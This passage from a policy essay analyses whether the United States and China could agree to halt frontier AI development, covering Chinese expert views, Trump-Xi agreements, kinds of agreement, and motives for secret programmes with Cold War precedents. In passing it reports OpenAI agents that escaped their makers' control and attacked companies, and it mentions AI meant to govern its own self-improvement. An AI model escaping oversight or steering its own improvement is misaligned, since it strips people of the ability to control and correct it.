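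Xu's conclusion does not follow from his premise. A developer can learn about a danger from someone else's test results, and rushing toward it is a bad way to learn if the first unmistakable sign is a disaster. Chinese labs might not trust test results from American competitors, but that is a reason to test jointly. Xu's employer, Huawei, also has a commercial interest in faster development, because it is China's main domestic supplier of AI computing equipment and would have more demand to fill. That interest was perhaps not pressing in September, since Xu said the same day that Huawei could not make enough equipment to meet Chinese demand.

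### Chinese support for red lines and a ban on superintelligence

In July, Zhong's article on the Qiushi website discussed the possibility of AI bringing the end of the world. Some of China's most prominent AI experts had already been working with Western scientists on limits for dangerous AI since at least 2024. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was therefore wrong when he claimed in September, according to 凤凰网, that nobody in China talks about AI ending the world.

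Chinese and Western scientists meet at the International Dialogues on AI Safety to discuss the dangers of AI. Participants in the second dialogue, held in Beijing in March 2024, drafted a Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence. *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024) lists among them Xue Lan; Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI; and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok.

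In this debate, a red line is something that no AI system should do or be able to do. People who support red lines accept that development must stop short of certain results, but they can still want all other development to continue at full speed. Xue therefore did not contradict himself by helping to draft red lines in 2024 and doubting the value of a slowdown in 2026.

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which some prominent Chinese figures signed, goes further and calls for a conditional ban on superintelligence. But it sets no date for stopping and no limit on training compute, so a Chinese signature on it is only weak evidence of support for halting work on the models that companies are training today.

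Chinese experts may find a red line easier to accept than a slowdown because it would let China catch up. Both countries would agree never to build a certain kind of system that neither has built yet, so China could keep working until it reached the same limit as the United States, whereas it would stay behind if both stopped today. That would suit a government that insists on an equal right to develop AI. American officials might dislike a red line because the lead they want to protect would shrink as both countries approached the limit.

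### What the main developers are aiming for

Several leading Chinese developers say openly that they want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) collects several such statements, including one from 2024 by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng: "Our destination is AGI." The head of Zhipu, Zhang Peng, said the company's original purpose was to find out what AGI is, not just to make money. Yang Zhilin named his company Moonshot because he saw reaching AGI as a moonshot. Liang apparently says the same in private. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports that the leaked transcript of a closed meeting with investors in May 2026 showed he was devoted to building AGI.

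Chinese scientists and companies do not all mean the same thing by AGI. Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO* describes AGI as mostly a matter of time if it is defined modestly, and one common definition requires only average human performance across a wide range of tasks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's paper uses a much stricter definition, under which AGI has to equal the most competent humans in every cognitive field. A company could meet the lower standard without coming near superintelligence.

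Thibodeau, who writes as jacquesthibs, has the impression that Chinese AI companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, is an exception. In a 2025 speech, he said AGI was certain to arrive and predicted that AI would then surpass human intelligence and repeatedly improve itself.

Chinese developers have also become more open about recursive self-improvement. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. The South China Morning Post's *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (June 2026) described Chinese developers trying to close the gap with Anthropic in this area. Some Chinese researchers now write about "L5" AI, which could govern its own improvement without human intervention. Gao would presumably want restrictions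 on an L5 system, since it might well be able to rewrite its own goals. It is less clear whether he would want them for Zhipu's next model, because people can still decide a model's purpose while it helps to train itself.

Self-improvement may also work differently in China. Americans usually imagine AI writing better AI inside a data centre, limited only by compute. In a passage translated in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zhang describes what he calls a closed loop, in which a machine with a brain, hands and feet acts in the world, observes the result and adjusts its model. This would probably run more slowly than the American version, because robots need time to handle objects. Qian thinks each country's vision reflects what it already has, which is factories and robots in China and chips in the United States. She thinks neither is well placed to recognise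 what the other is building.

Chinese labs currently lack the resources their goals require. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and Qian estimates that salaries at leading Chinese labs are roughly an eighth of those in America. A shortage of compute also gives researchers less freedom to try new ideas. Qian warns that Americans mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, and this warning also applies to a phrase like "fully self-training".

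Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, one of the experts in Thompson's article, says Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers. They expect American labs to solve the hard problems of alignment and security, and plan to use the solutions. This plan could work for methods American labs publish, but not for those they keep secret or never find. Expecting others to make the technology safe also gives Chinese labs little reason to want a halt.

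### "AI Plus" and the aims of the state

The Chinese government's main AI policy of recent years is the AI Plus initiative, meaning AI plus another field, such as manufacturing or scientific research. The government launched a similar programme, Internet Plus, in 2015. Chan says that nobody "won" the internet, and that the question was who could make the most of it in the long run.

AI Plus does not refer directly to AGI. China's 2017 AI development plan mentioned it only once, in a passage about mathematical models, and Xi did not mention it when he spoke to the Politburo about AI in 2025. The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", so other official texts that use it may not mean AGI. After the Politburo used the term in 2023, an article in People's Daily explained that it meant AI that can handle many kinds of task, as opposed to AI made for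 a single task. Chan concludes that Chinese policymakers see AI as a powerful technology like electricity, and do not expect a sudden break in human history. Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that AGI is not their goal.

Matt Sheehan told Thompson that AI is "far and away" the technology China's leaders care most about. He thinks the difference between the two countries lies in how they interpret AI news. Americans ask whether every new result means AGI is close, while Chinese leaders judge it without that conclusion in mind.

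Beijing might be hiding its real aims, so Chan looks at what it does as well as what it says. In February 2026 he named three things that a government sprinting towards AGI would do:

- It would import as many advanced Nvidia chips as it could. Beijing has instead limited imports to protect its own chip industry.
- It would bring the country's compute together for one project. Chan saw no sign of the state taking over data centres from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.
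- It would keep its best models secret. Beijing has instead promoted open-weight models.

The second is the most convincing, because a country short of chips would have good reason to pool them if it wanted to win quickly. The first is more ambiguous, because a government that expected a long contest with the United States might refuse American chips for fear that Washington would cut off the supply. The third may be changing. Leaders of Chinese labs said in July that nobody in government had pressed them to close their models, but Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) notes that Beijing was reportedly considering limiting exports of the most advanced ones.

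Some observers reject Chan's reading. The Wire China calls it a misconception that Beijing's focus on deployment means China is not interested in AGI. Chorzempa considers himself an outlier in believing that Chinese firms are more committed to AGI and recursive self-improvement than most people think. But his evidence is about companies, and Chan agrees that the companies want AGI. A state can promote robots in factories while private firms use investors' money to pursue AGI. Zhipu and another AI company, MiniMax, together raised over a billion dollars on the Hong Kong stock market in one week of January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*.

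The Chinese government's policy therefore puts China in a different race from the United States, but China's leading companies are in much the same one. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* adds two races in which China is strong: open models and putting AI into physical products such as cars. A moratorium on frontier development would barely affect the second.

### If Beijing expects to catch up

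Chan also argues that many people in China do not think the first country to reach AGI will win everything. Even if the United States gets there first, they expect China to catch up quickly and perhaps overtake it. His evidence comes largely from AGI-Next, a summit that Tsinghua University and Zhipu held in Beijing in January 2026. Yao Shunyu of Tencent said there that Chinese teams can quickly copy a technical approach once someone has shown that it works, as they did with electric cars. The computer scientist Yang Qiang gave the example of the internet, which began in America and was later used in China to build WeChat.

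Other speakers at the summit were more pessimistic. Researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and leading start-ups saw less than a 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, warned that the gap might be growing. Yao thought China could realistically catch up in three to five years, but saw its lack of advanced chipmaking machines as the main technical obstacle. Someone with these views could still believe that China will eventually catch up, but hardly that it will do so quickly.

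None of these people sets government policy, and Chan offers less evidence that China's leaders share their confidence. If the leaders do, it affects their choice in two ways. The first is that it weakens their motive to race. In the earlier worked example, first place was worth 100 and second place 10, so a mutual race without a catastrophe was worth 55 to a country with an even chance of either. Suppose Chinese leaders think that whoever comes second soon catches up, so that first place is worth 65 and second place 45. Winning then adds 20 instead of 90, and they have much less reason to take risks for it.

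Expecting to catch up later makes losing the race more bearable, and so weakens the motive to sign a halt. Suppose Chinese leaders give China a one-in-five chance of coming first and see a 20% risk of catastrophe in a race. On a scale where catastrophe is worth 0 and a lasting win is worth 100, they value a joint halt at only 35 because it would leave China behind. If they fear a lasting defeat, which they value at 10, the race is worth 0.8 × (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10) = 22.4 to them, and they sign. If they expect to catch up, they value coming first at 65 and coming second at 45. The race is then worth 0.8 × (0.2 × 65 + 0.8 × 45) = 39.2, and they refuse unless they put the risk of catastrophe above about 29%.

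These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but they illustrate why a rival that is relaxed about the race can be harder to bring to an agreement than one that fears losing. Telling a relaxed government that it is about to lose will not persuade it, but evidence that AI is dangerous might. Export controls might too, if they destroyed its confidence in catching up, though they would also revive its fear of defeat and its motive to race.

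The belief depends on gradual progress. A country can copy an electric car a few years after its rival starts selling one. With recursive self-improvement, AI systems would help design their successors, and the follower might not get those few years. Chan wrote in February 2026, before Framework 3.0 described recursive self-improvement as an already visible tendency and before Qiushi warned of an "intelligence explosion". If China's leaders come to believe those warnings, they will have more reason both to race and to sign a halt, and their choice will depend more on whether they think the United States would keep its word.

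### How far these views are evidence of policy

Chinese officials listen to some of the people quoted here. Xue is a counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet, and often advises officials. Xi met Liang of DeepSeek in 2025, and Premier Li Qiang invited the founder of MiniMax to a meeting in early 2026. Yao Xu of CGAIG, a think tank at Fudan University, says that policymaking in China "isn't a black box", because officials consult companies and experts before they draft rules. The remarks in Hong Kong are therefore a fair sample of the advice that Chinese officials hear in public.

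Advisers may say something different in private. The foreign ministry and the state newspapers had already attacked the American proposals in September, so an adviser who endorsed them in December would have contradicted both. Agreement among the Hong Kong speakers is therefore weaker evidence of their own views than it would be in a country where experts can criticise the government freely. Gao's exception and Xue's warning deserve more weight because neither man had to mention the danger.

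Company statements may also be self-serving or poorly informed. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) reports that one analyst suspected the pessimists at AGI-Next of lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia chips. Executives who talk about AGI may be trying to impress investors, although Liang's leaked remarks to investors matched what he had said in public two years earlier. The conflicting reports about open models suggest that companies do not always know what their government is planning.

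China's commerce ministry more or less treated Amodei's essay as if he spoke for the White House, a claim Americans would not accept. Gao and Xu do not speak for the Politburo either. On the day of Xu's remarks, Representative Ro Khanna asked Chinese labs to help pace frontier AI development, according to *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026). A lab could agree to slow its own work, but only the Chinese government could make the lab's competitors do the same or let foreign inspectors in to check.

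## The American position, and what the two governments have agreed

Premise 3 of the objection, that the rival will not agree to stop, is better supported for the United States than for China. Chinese officials have rejected a slowdown on American terms but said little about one that would bind both countries equally, whereas President Trump has rejected anything that would hold AI back. His government has still agreed with China on several smaller measures, some only orally.

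### Whether Washington would stop

Trump stated his position most clearly on 19 November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," he said, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He uses "SI", short for superintelligence, to mean AI in general, so he was rejecting limits on today's models as well as on superhuman ones. He also called the technology "almost completely good" and said people must manage its "bad elements" carefully. At the time of his September meeting with Xi, he had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

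The word "globalist" suggests that Trump was thinking mainly of international bodies. His government had rejected their efforts to regulate AI by November 2025, according to Reuters' *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025). But the phrase "anything to control or stifle" also covers a halt agreed between two governments, which would not need such a body.

Trump accepts some international arrangements. Four days before his speech, the United States and nine partner countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. In September he urged three-way arms control talks with Russia and China, according to a White House fact sheet that Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) largely reproduced. He is therefore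 willing to discuss limits on nuclear weapons, but he seems to think of AI mainly as a source of wealth. He told the APEC leaders that AI was bringing "extraordinary prosperity and growth" to people everywhere.

We can't be certain from a speech what Trump would do if Xi offered him a halt with inspections, or from China's editorials what Xi would do. But Trump rejected every kind of limit when no one had made him an offer, while Chinese officials were responding to a proposal that would have left China behind. A Chinese official therefore has good reason to doubt that the United States would stop.

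House Speaker Mike Johnson's objection is narrower than Trump's. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's first essay, he told CNN that Congress should resist an emergency moratorium because "China will overlap us". ChinaTechNews' *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026) reprinted the remark from Fox News. Two days later he said AI companies could regulate themselves and that "if they want to slow it down, they should", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

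These two positions are hard to reconcile. If every leading American company slowed down voluntarily, the United States would lose as much of its lead as if Congress had ordered the slowdown. Johnson may expect voluntary slowdowns to be short, since a company can speed up again as soon as a competitor does. He was talking about a moratorium in the United States alone. His claim is premise 2, which is true of a long halt and false of a short one. It does not show what he would think of a halt that also bound China. He expected Trump and Xi to "make commitments to one another", but he rejected a transnational agency to regulate AI.

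Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has spoken for the administration on much of its AI diplomacy. On 20 November he said that staying ahead of China was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use to break into computer networks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In May he had credited the American lead with making talks possible, and doubted that the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead, as Avcioglu (2026) reported in *US can hold AI talks with China*. By the same reasoning, the United States might be reluctant to negotiate limits while it is ahead. So far it has been willing to hold talks but not to stop developing AI.

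Better models help defenders find and repair weaknesses before attackers find them. But a lead over China does not protect against an American model that escapes its makers' control, and the agents that escaped in July were OpenAI's. The argument is also weaker against a mutual halt than against a one-sided one, because a mutual halt would stop Chinese models from improving too. Bessent could reply that attackers already have capable open-weight models and would keep them during a halt, so defenders need further progress to cope. That worry is reasonable, but it assumes that progress helps defenders more than attackers.

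### Dissent, and what Congress could do

Sanders, Casar and Ansari want the United States to pause AI development whether or not China does. Some Republicans also want restrictions, but only ones that preserve America's lead. Amy Kremer, a member of the Republican National Committee who chairs a group called Humans First, told Fox News that the country needed guardrails for children, workers and national security "while making sure China doesn't win the AI race".

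The Democrats will control both chambers from January, so Republicans will no longer be able to block a House vote on a pause. Trump could still veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Congress has even less power over a mutual halt. It can urge the president to negotiate with Beijing but cannot negotiate in his place, and a formal treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. With overwhelming majorities, opponents of the race could impose a pause on American companies, to which premises 1 and 2 apply directly, but they would still need a willing president to get a pause that bound China.

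### From Geneva to the White House

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first formal talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. Six months later, in Lima, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said this before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

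The White House issued a written statement on the Lima understanding. Pravda's Slovak report *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia* quotes the statement, in which the two leaders also stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The quoted passage does not explain what human control requires or how either country could check that the other was exercising it. Biden had two months left in office, and it was unclear whether more talks would follow.

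Xi raised AI again when he met Trump in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, listing it among the areas where the two countries could work together. The White House's response was unclear, according to The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025). In May 2026 the two leaders agreed in Beijing to begin a dialogue between their governments, which China's foreign ministry confirmed a few days later (South China Morning Post, 2026). Bessent described a narrower purpose, a protocol on best practices that would keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", which the two rivals can easily agree on because it restrains neither of them.

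The best-documented agreements are those of September 2026, when Xi visited Washington. Each government published its own text. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), lists the same two commitments in almost the same words, but calls the first a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The next exchange was to take place "in November 2026" according to Beijing and "by November 2026" according to Washington.

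The White House also claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese list contains no such item, and China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The name makes little difference to a channel that only carries messages, but it could matter a great deal in a treaty. One government could claim that a ban on "superintelligence" covered all advanced AI, and the other that it covered only machines far beyond human ability.

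The two governments publicly made the same commitments on AI, which still has some value. They did not do so on coal. The American fact sheet includes Chinese imports of at least 10 million tons in each of the next two years, which are not on the Chinese list. The matching commitments on AI are also an improvement on 2025, when several informal deals between the two governments collapsed because, as The Diplomat put it, they "couldn't agree on what they had agreed upon".

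Officials on both sides expected the dialogue to grow. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent suggested it could later cover AI agents that nobody can control and ways to keep cyber and biological weapons capabilities from non-state actors. The Straits Times reported that on 10 November he said he expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He added that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries.

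### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on the day of Trump's APEC speech. According to the foreign ministry's account, Xi called on both countries to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, and Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence". The account describes no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

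The only specific news came from Bessent, who said in a television interview the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans must be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". VOA found that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both Bessent's version and that of China's state news agency, Xinhua, in which Xi speaks only of keeping AI under human control. Xi has used that phrase about AI in general since 2023, so it does not confirm that he accepted a military limit.

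The understanding Bessent described is much broader than the Lima one because it covers all major military operations, not just nuclear weapons. But its wording is known only from an American official's interview. If the two governments later disagreed about what they had promised, neither could cite a text.

It may also depend heavily on Trump and Xi themselves, and Trump has two years left in office. He told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

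By early December it was unclear whether either the dialogue or the incident channel was working. According to The Free Press Journal, Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, had apparently not held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. Officials may have met privately, but if no exchange took place in November, the governments missed the only deadline in their September texts. The leaders were due to meet again in Miami in December.

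### What each kind of agreement would cost

The two governments have discussed three kinds of measure that are easy to mistake for progress towards a halt. These measures differ greatly in what a government would have to give up.

| Kind of agreement | What a government gives up | Written commitment by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Secrecy about some of its accidents | A channel, in two matching texts, with no published rules on what to report |
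| Limits on military use | Some speed in making military decisions | A White House statement of 2024 on nuclear weapons, and nothing on other operations |
| Shared safety standards | Freedom to release or train models that fail an agreed test | None |
| A halt | More capable models, and secrecy about its data centres | None |

Incident notification takes little effort, but it only works if both sides know what counts as an incident. Gong Ke told the Hong Kong forum that the governments should align their definitions of AI accidents and decide which ones they must report. If the channel covered only accidents that harm the other country, Washington would not have had to report the attack by OpenAI's escaped agents on American companies, although Chinese experts would have learned a lot from it. A detailed account of an accident also shows a rival what a country's best models can do, so both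 governments have a reason to report late or vaguely.

A serious limit on military use would mean giving up more. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Requiring a person to take part would slow those decisions, but how much depends on the meaning of "involved" and "major", which nobody has defined. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation in five seconds is "involved", and Liao warns that commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations. Each government could decide for itself which operations are "major".

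Safety standards vary most in what they would require each side to give up. If engineers merely exchange testing methods, as Bessent expects, their governments give up only some know-how. A binding standard would force a company to hold back a model that failed its tests. Bessent spoke only of tests before release, which would leave companies free to train stronger models and use them internally. If a standard also required a developer to stop training after a failed test, it would amount to a conditional halt. Governments could gradually tighten standards into such a halt, which they could not do with a hotline or a rule about weapons.

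A halt is the only one of the four that would stop a government from making its AI as powerful as it can. The United States would give up the chance to extend its lead, and China the chance to catch up. Each would also have to let the other see enough of its data centres to confirm that it had stopped. A government that readily accepts a hotline may therefore have no interest in a halt.

### Whether small agreements lead to larger ones

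Supporters of gradual diplomacy argue that governments have to learn to cooperate on easy matters before they can manage hard ones. One contributor to DigiChina's specialist forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the new institutions for handling shared vulnerabilities a "profound yet less eye-catching" achievement of the May summit. CGAIG, the Fudan University think tank, considers the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) was more sceptical, concluding after the same summit that future engagement would manage tensions and limit risks without resolving the core conflicts.

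The Cold War provides mixed evidence on whether small agreements between rivals lead to larger ones. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later, and agreed to limit some of their missiles in 1972. But the Soviet nuclear arsenal kept growing until the mid-1980s, so the arms race that the hotline was meant to make safer continued for more than twenty years. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had also frightened both governments, and that fear may have led to both the hotline and the test ban, rather than the first agreement leading to the second.

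Small agreements on AI could help by spreading evidence of danger. Candid reports of American accidents might alert Chinese developers to dangers that Eric Xu of Huawei suggested they cannot yet sense in their own models. But the reports might not persuade anyone, since Chinese state media already suspect that American warnings are a trick to slow China down. Results from tests that the two countries ran together would be harder to dismiss.

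Small agreements would do little to build trust, because a government that keeps an easy promise gives little reason to think it would keep a hard one. Breaking an easy promise is more informative. If Washington or Beijing agreed to report serious accidents and then hid one, the other would be right to doubt any promise to halt AI development.

The opposite worry is that small agreements will replace large ones. Leaders who have set up a dialogue can point to it when voters or scientists ask what they are doing about the danger. American officials have also chosen measures that do not constrain the AI race. Bessent said the understanding on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition" and presented it as a major achievement of Trump's trip.

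For now, the small agreement does little to prevent a halt, because Trump would refuse one whether or not the dialogue existed. The danger would be greater under an undecided president, who could cite the inactive dialogue as a respectable reason to wait.

So far, there is little sign that small agreements are leading to larger ones. Two and a half years after the Geneva talks, the governments have agreed twice to hold a dialogue and may not yet have held the round they promised for November. A longer communiqué from Miami about human control would change little. It would be more useful for the two governments to agree on a list of reportable accidents or jointly test a model from each country, because negotiating a halt would also require shared definitions and a way to measure what a model can do.

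## Why a government that signed might run a secret programme

Premise 4 of the objection is that if Washington and Beijing signed a moratorium, the rival would be tempted to develop forbidden AI in secret. No government has ever signed a limit on frontier AI, so the evidence has to come from reasoning about what a cheater would want and from older weapons agreements, at least one of which a government broke on a huge scale.

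### What counts as a secret programme

In premise 4, a secret programme means forbidden work that a state backs or tolerates and hides from the other parties. A small team working on forbidden algorithms would count, even without a large training run. But the definition excludes much of what would alarm a suspicious rival.

Some AI development would remain legal under the draft by Scher and colleagues. Anyone could train a model with fewer than 10²² operations without asking. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, so a developer could legally carry out a run of 10²³ operations if it declared the run, but not in secret. A laboratory doing approved work is not a secret programme, even if it is guarded and looks suspicious in satellite photographs.

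A government can also keep the capacity to start again. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, but under a presidential directive it could carry out a simple test within six to ten months, according to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a study from SWP, a German security policy institute. The equivalent for AI would be idle chips, engineers who could return from other work, and a plan for a training run. Keeping these ready doesn't violate the agreement unless the agreement limits them. Scher and colleagues propose limiting the chips by prohibiting clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip, and 16 of the chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Ready capacity shortens a breakout, which is a move from compliance to forbidden development to gain a decisive lead.

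A government can also break out of the agreement openly, by announcing its withdrawal and resuming training. This may do great harm, but its rival knows that the agreement is over and can respond.

Finally, a company might train a forbidden model without its government's knowledge. This would be a law enforcement problem, but it would become a secret programme if officials found out and let the work continue. Foreign intelligence agencies would struggle to tell the two situations apart, and a government caught cheating could blame a company. That excuse would be more believable for AI than for missiles, because private companies do most frontier AI development in both countries.

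### Four reasons to cheat

The most obvious motive is to gain an advantage while the rival has stopped development, which would be easier than gaining one in an open race. China could hope to close a gap of about seven months. The United States could hope to make its lead permanent, and it would have more compute available for a secret programme. If American compute is ten times China's, as Astral Codex Ten put it, a secret American project using 5% of the country's compute would have half as much as all of China.

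A government may also cheat as insurance. It would prefer that both sides complied, but it fears learning two years later that it alone did. American officials would point to the secrecy of the Chinese state, and Chinese officials to America's chips and a president who has promised never to stifle AI.

A secret programme may also continue because political leaders do not fully control their agencies. Armies, intelligence services and laboratories have to carry out the agreements that leaders sign, and some of their staff will think the leaders naive or fear for their own careers. President Richard Nixon ordered the destruction of American stocks of toxin weapons in 1970. Five years later a Senate committee learned that a CIA officer had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people. In China, the army and the Ministry of State Security both have reasons to want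 advanced AI, and local governments fund AI companies. A leader in either country may intend to comply but not know about a secret programme, or may avoid finding out about one.

The last motive is a government's belief that its own project would be the safe one. This belief is strongest in a government that takes the danger seriously. If officials expect somebody to build superintelligence eventually, they may conclude that the country with the most careful engineers has a duty to build it first. Americans could borrow the argument from Amodei, who says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Chinese officials could borrow it from Zhong's article on the Qiushi website, which blamed the escape of OpenAI's agents on the American habit of leaving AI to the market. A milder version would appeal to scientists in both countries, who could say they need a stronger model to learn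 how to control one.

### How two governments could cheat without wanting to

The insurance motive can lead both governments to run secret programmes even if each would prefer that neither did. In the assurance game worked through earlier, each government preferred a joint halt but would race if it thought there was more than about a 37% chance that its rival was racing.

Suppose both governments have signed and are complying, but each thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is cheating. American analysts then notice a guarded data centre in western China that uses more electricity than its declared work should need. The cause is bad design, but the analysts do not know this, and they judge that such a site is three times as likely to exist if China is cheating as if it is not. Their estimate of the chance that China is cheating therefore rises from 20% to 43%, as the odds go from 1 to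 4 to 3 to 4. Washington starts a secret programme in response.

The Chinese government soon detects signs of the American project, reasons the same way and starts its own. Each government can now find real evidence that the other is cheating, even though neither wanted to cheat.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes the same mechanism: weak verification gives states more reason to defect pre-emptively. Baker assumes that without good verification governments are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game with little trust. The example above also leaves out a less drastic option. A government that wanted only insurance could keep chips and staff ready, within the rules, and start work if its suspicions grew. That would be enough if it could catch up quickly after a late start. Otherwise, it would have to start before it was sure its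 suspicions were right.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 and almost immediately began the worst known case of cheating on an arms treaty. The convention bans developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but allows research for protective purposes, such as vaccines. It does not provide for inspections. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

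In 1973 the Soviet leadership decided to create Biopreparat. It was nominally a civilian organisation for medicines and vaccines, but it worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases as weapons. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, estimated after emigrating in 1992 that the whole Soviet biological weapons programme had employed about 60,000 people at its peak. He also said that one plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have made 300 tons of anthrax in less than a year of war.

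Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention, but they badly underestimated the scale of its programme. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials publicly doubted this explanation but could not prove a violation. Western governments learned the programme's scale only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. In 1992, two decades after the Soviet Union signed the convention, President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme and ordered it to end.

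Many scientists in the Soviet programme believed that the United States was cheating too. Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but Soviet officials told their staff that this was a trick. Alibek said that he believed them until December 1991, when he visited American sites with a Soviet delegation and found no weapons programme. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that the FBI used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme. If he is right, the United States helped to create the fear that led the Soviet Union to cheat, or at least made the cheating easier to justify.

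Insurance explains only part of the programme. A modest research effort would have protected the Soviet Union against surprise without plants that could make anthrax by the ton. Soviet planners evidently also wanted a weapon that their enemy had given up. Suspicion of America was also convenient for the agencies involved, where tens of thousands of jobs depended on it. Russia has never opened its military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors, so outsiders cannot confirm what the army did after Yeltsin's order.

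The Soviet case is strong evidence that a signature alone does not ensure compliance. It is weaker evidence about a moratorium with inspections, because the treaty Soviet leaders broke gave nobody the right to inspect.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Governments behaved better under an even looser arrangement. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban in Geneva, though they had no treaty or inspectors. The Soviet Union exploded two more bombs in early November, and after that none of the three tested for almost three years. Some American scientists warned that the Soviet Union could be testing secretly in underground caverns, but Russia's 1996 list of Soviet tests contains none from that period.

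The moratorium on nuclear testing weakened before it collapsed. At the end of 1959, President Dwight Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing, although he promised to give notice first. France, which had made no commitment to stop, tested its first bomb in February 1960, and Soviet officials complained that France's allies would benefit. The physicist Andrei Sakharov later recalled that Khrushchev told Soviet weapons scientists in July 1961 that they would resume testing in the autumn. The Soviet government announced the decision at the end of August, when preparations were far advanced. It resumed testing on 1 September and by early November had carried out more than 50 explosions, including the most powerful in history. The United States resumed testing underground on 15 September.

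The Soviet Union prepared in secret to resume nuclear testing, but it resumed openly. It probably wanted both the technical gain from a long series of tests and the political effect of huge explosions during a crisis over Berlin, and secret tests would not have had that political effect. A government that wanted AI to impress its rivals might likewise prefer to withdraw from a moratorium openly.

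The United States also did questionable work during the nuclear test moratorium. With Eisenhower's approval, the Los Alamos laboratory secretly carried out 35 very small experiments to find out whether an accident could set off a nuclear explosion in a warhead. Some released a trace of nuclear energy. Washington did not regard them as weapons tests, but it did not ask whether Moscow agreed. The experiments found real safety problems, and they are the nearest parallel to an AI laboratory that secretly trains a forbidden model for the sake of safety.

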